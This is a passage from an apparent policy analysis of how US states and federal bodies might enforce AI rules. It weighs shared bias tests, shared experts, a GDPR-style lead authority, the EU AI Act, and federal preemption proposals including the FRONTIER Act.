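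### Shared tests and shared experts

These arrangements don't help the hiring vendor that passes one office's bias test and fails another's, so someone has to choose the test in advance. A state could ask its AG or a technical agency to publish one, with a safe harbor for companies that follow it. The test might, for example, compare men's and women's selection rates among at least 1,000 applicants and check whether chance could explain the gap. A vendor that ran the test honestly and passed would owe no penalty, whichever office sued.

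Some states already give legal protection to companies that follow recognized standards. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard a defense in some data breach suits. Texas' AI act protects a company that finds a violation through internal review, if it also substantially follows a recognized risk management framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

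The main risk is that the agency chooses a bad test. If the guidance had named only the 80 percent rule, no office could have penalized a model that passed it, even if the gap between groups was too wide to be explained by chance. Vendors would also design their models to pass the official test and ignore whatever it left out, and guidance becomes outdated quickly. To reduce the damage, the safe harbor could cover penalties but not injunctions, so that a judge could still order a vendor to fix its model, and it could expire after two years unless the agency renewed it.

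Shared experts are less controversial. Many offices can't afford an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, but ten offices could share one for $25,000 each. States already share tax auditors through the Multistate Tax Commission, which a group of states created by compact in 1967. It audits large companies for several states at once, and each state decides what to do with the results. A similar commission for AI could test chatbots and read audit reports for any member that asked. It would also keep the knowledge in government instead of with a private law firm.

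When offices share an expert, any mistake the expert makes affects all of them, and they lose the chance to compare two independent methods. For an office with no technical staff, these drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of having an expert.

### Europe's lead authority

The European Union faced a similar problem in privacy law because every member country has its own national authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, when a company handles personal data across borders, the authority in the country of its main European establishment usually leads the case. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the national authorities, settles the dispute. The board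 needs a two-thirds majority at first, and the lead authority must follow its decision.

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the largest cases. The Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million over how the company explained its use of data. Eight other authorities objected, and the fine rose to €225 million after the board's decision. The dispute procedure can therefore correct a lenient lead authority.

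It can't make the lead authority act quickly. The privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on May 25, 2018, the GDPR's first day. The Irish authority announced its final decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. An AI company might replace its models several times in that period. The EU has since adopted deadlines that apply from April 2027. A lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and can take another 12 in complex cases.

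A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so it can face stacked penalties in Europe too. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. OpenAI was once in the same position, and Italy, acting alone, blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. The company later made its Dublin office responsible for European users' data, which put the Irish authority in charge.

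An American version would need an act of Congress or an agreement among the states. California's AG would lead most cases against large AI developers, and Florida would have to object to a draft instead of suing. A developer could get a different lead AG by moving to Austin, because the Texas AG might go easier on a large local employer. A board of AGs could outvote a lenient lead, but a two-thirds vote would take 34 of the 50 AGs, and neither party holds that many offices. That requirement might force the parties to cooperate or leave every disputed case unresolved.

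The EU's AI Act divides enforcement by product instead. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Amendments in 2026 extended its authority to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities kept some fields, such as law enforcement, border control and financial institutions.

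Under this division, the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, and the Spanish authority supervises a hiring tool that a Spanish company has built on those models. This puts the scarcest technical staff on the hardest cases. But if the AI Office does nothing about ChatGPT, no national authority can enforce the same duties in its place. Privacy authorities keep their own powers, so OpenAI still has more than one European regulator.

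### What the president and the agencies have tried

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the US attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

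The order doesn't displace any state law by itself. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid regulation under one, so the task force must persuade judges case by case. By contrast, the threat of losing broadband money gives legislators a reason to weaken or delay their own laws.

The main test was in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the state's 2024 AI law in April 2026. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unequal results but exempted efforts to increase diversity. This was not a preemption argument, since Congress had passed no AI statute that Colorado's law could conflict with.

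Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on May 14. No court ever ruled on the claim, so the task force got no precedent, though it could fairly say it got much of what it wanted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed to the change, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the 2024 law once and had been arguing about it since they passed it.

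On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a different theory. Under its proposed policy statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind judges, although a company could cite it in court. The FTC itself encouraged states to copy its own statute in the 1960s. The AGs of 22 states and the District of Columbia separately opposed attempts by the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Two of the 22 were Republicans.

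### The bills in Congress

Congress came closest to broad preemption in 2025, when it considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the proposal, as KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The proposal was easy to oppose because it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

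The White House tried again in March 2026, recommending a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* explains that states could still enforce general child protection laws, but would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". They also couldn't penalize developers for what third parties do with the developers' models. This restriction would reach beyond AI statutes, and would probably rule out many of the cases California's AG could bring against suppliers who know their customers will misuse a product.

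On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the draft would preempt only laws that target the development of AI models, which appears to leave states free to regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still seek penalties, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

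In July the same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states and their cities and counties to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. The sponsors' *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The bill drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress changed it. It would leave in place generally applicable laws, state laws that protect minors from AI systems, state rules for businesses that use AI, and rules for state governments' own purchases.

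| Proposal | State rules it would remove | State enforcers it would remove | Does general consumer law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; the task force asks courts to strike down laws one at a time | None | Yes |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development; penalties on developers for third parties' conduct | Any office that enforces those rules | Mostly; general child protection laws expressly do |
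| House draft, June 2026 | Laws that target AI development, for three years | None for the new federal duties, but a federal suit freezes a state's | Probably |
| FTC proposed statement, July 2026 | Laws that a court finds in conflict with the federal scheme | None | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on frontier risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State agencies and local prosecutors in those areas; AGs can opt in to enforce the federal duties | Yes, though some court orders under it might not |

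Most of the claims against OpenAI would survive the FRONTIER Act, since they rest on general consumer, privacy, child safety and nuisance laws. Texas could still collect penalties for false claims about safety. Its request that an outside evaluator approve each new model is more likely to be preempted. The bill preempts any "order, or other requirement" that puts new duties on developers in the three areas, and outside evaluation is one of them. Texas would argue that the order enforces a general law, which the bill protects, while OpenAI would argue that an order about how one developer tests its models targets AI developers by definition. California's request for changes to OpenAI's testing could raise the same dispute if a judge's order included outside audits or incident reports.

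The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on July 23. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached a House vote. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, says Democrats will hold both chambers by then. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

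Trahan has already changed the bill's terms, and a November 19 summary calls for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal one. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Trahan. The new version removes much of what he had bargained for. His office argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that a uniform standard prevents a patchwork of state laws, but a floor would override only the weaker laws, and stricter ones could still differ from state to state. President Trump could also veto a bill with such a floor.

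### A federal standard that states enforce

Congress can set one rule and still let many offices enforce it, as it did in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The act requires websites aimed at children to get parents' consent before collecting data from those under 13, and the FTC writes the detailed rules. A state AG who thinks a company broke the rules can sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents, after sending the FTC notice and a copy of the complaint if feasible. The FTC can join the case. If the FTC has already sued, a state can't start a new suit against the same defendant over the same violations until the federal case ends.

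States have used this power alone and jointly. In 2016 New York settled COPPA claims against Viacom, Mattel and two other companies on its own. In 2019 New York and the FTC together obtained $170 million from Google over YouTube's tracking of children, of which New York received $34 million. All of these cases applied the same federal law. If judges disagree about its meaning, the US Supreme Court can settle the question for the whole country, which it can't do for fifty separate state consumer laws.

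The FRONTIER Act copies much of COPPA's procedure. A state AG who opts in can seek the same penalties as the US attorney general, up to $1 million per violation per day. A company large enough to need an outside auditor could therefore owe $30 million for going 30 days without one. But the bill restricts states more than COPPA does. Only federal officials have a stated right to see the materials behind an audit, so a state may have to build its case from the report. A federal suit also pauses state suits, including those already under way. The pause ends if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits.

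Suppose New York has spent a year preparing a strong case against a developer close to the president. The Justice Department could file its own suit over the same violations, pause New York's case and then settle for very little. Whether New York could continue would depend on whether a court treated the settlement as a binding decision. Congress could address this by letting the state's case resume after a settlement and crediting the company for what it had already paid.

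The bill also doesn't mention district attorneys. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets them sue over business practices that violate federal law, and in 2023 a federal appeals court held that COPPA doesn't preempt state claims over conduct that COPPA forbids. A California district attorney could argue that a UCL suit over a developer's violation of a federal safety framework is allowed because it imposes no new obligation. The developer would reply that Congress chose who can enforce the standard. If Congress wants only AGs to enforce it, it should write that into the bill so that courts don't face another argument like the one over SB 53.

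Under a federal floor, someone must decide whether a state law is more protective. In 2010, Congress provided that state consumer finance laws survive if they protect consumers more than federal law does, and it let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on disputed cases. Some AI laws would be easy to compare, since a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one. It would be harder to judge a rule requiring developers to publish detailed test results, which might inform the public or might help attackers. An agency that decides such questions can also reverse its position after an election.

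The AGs want more than a floor. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to regulate AI development quickly, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). They asked that the federal rules not preempt state laws and that state AGs have full authority to enforce them. Their proposal would help with detection but leave every existing difference between states in place. It would also give the signers more power, which is a reason to be as skeptical of it as of the companies' proposals.

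Preemption may give frontier developers less uniformity than its sponsors suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that became law were modest and close to what companies already did. Preemption would still spare developers some duplicate reports, but none of the preemption bills would change how UDAP laws count violations. Credits and clear counting rules would address that problem better than preemption.

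The case for a federal standard is stronger on other grounds. A frontier model is the same product in every state, a federal agency can afford specialists that Vermont can't, and no state has yet brought a case under a frontier safety law. Preempting those laws would therefore remove little existing enforcement, provided the states can sue when the federal government doesn't. Otherwise, enforcement would depend on one administration's willingness to act.

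The table compares the main options. The last two rows assume that Congress replaces state rules on frontier models and leaves general consumer law alone.

| Arrangement | Detection | Consistency | Political risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive AG enforcement | Falls where local offices have their own sources | One position within a state, no change between states | One official can block or misuse enforcement |
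| Notice to the AG, then a right to proceed | Almost unchanged | Fewer surprise and duplicate suits | Small; the AG gets an early warning |
| Florida's division | Good for local fraud; AI cases depend mostly on the AG | Clear for local cases, less so for statewide ones | AG controls nearly all AI cases |
| Credit for penalties paid | May discourage a second office | Limits repeated penalties, leaves duties different | Little change |
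| Technical guidance with a safe harbor | Easier to check, but misses what the test misses | Large gain for technical duties | Companies lobby whoever writes the test |
| Shared experts | Large gain for small offices | Fewer clashing methods | Little change; each office still picks its cases |
| Lead authority, as in the GDPR | Complaints come from everywhere, but the lead can stall | One decision per company | Lead may favor a local employer; others can outvote it |
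| Federal standard, federal enforcement only | Depends on one agency's staff and sources | One standard | One administration can stop enforcement |
| Federal standard, state AGs can sue | Keeps many enforcers | One text, with federal courts to settle its meaning | Low, unless a federal suit can permanently freeze a state's |
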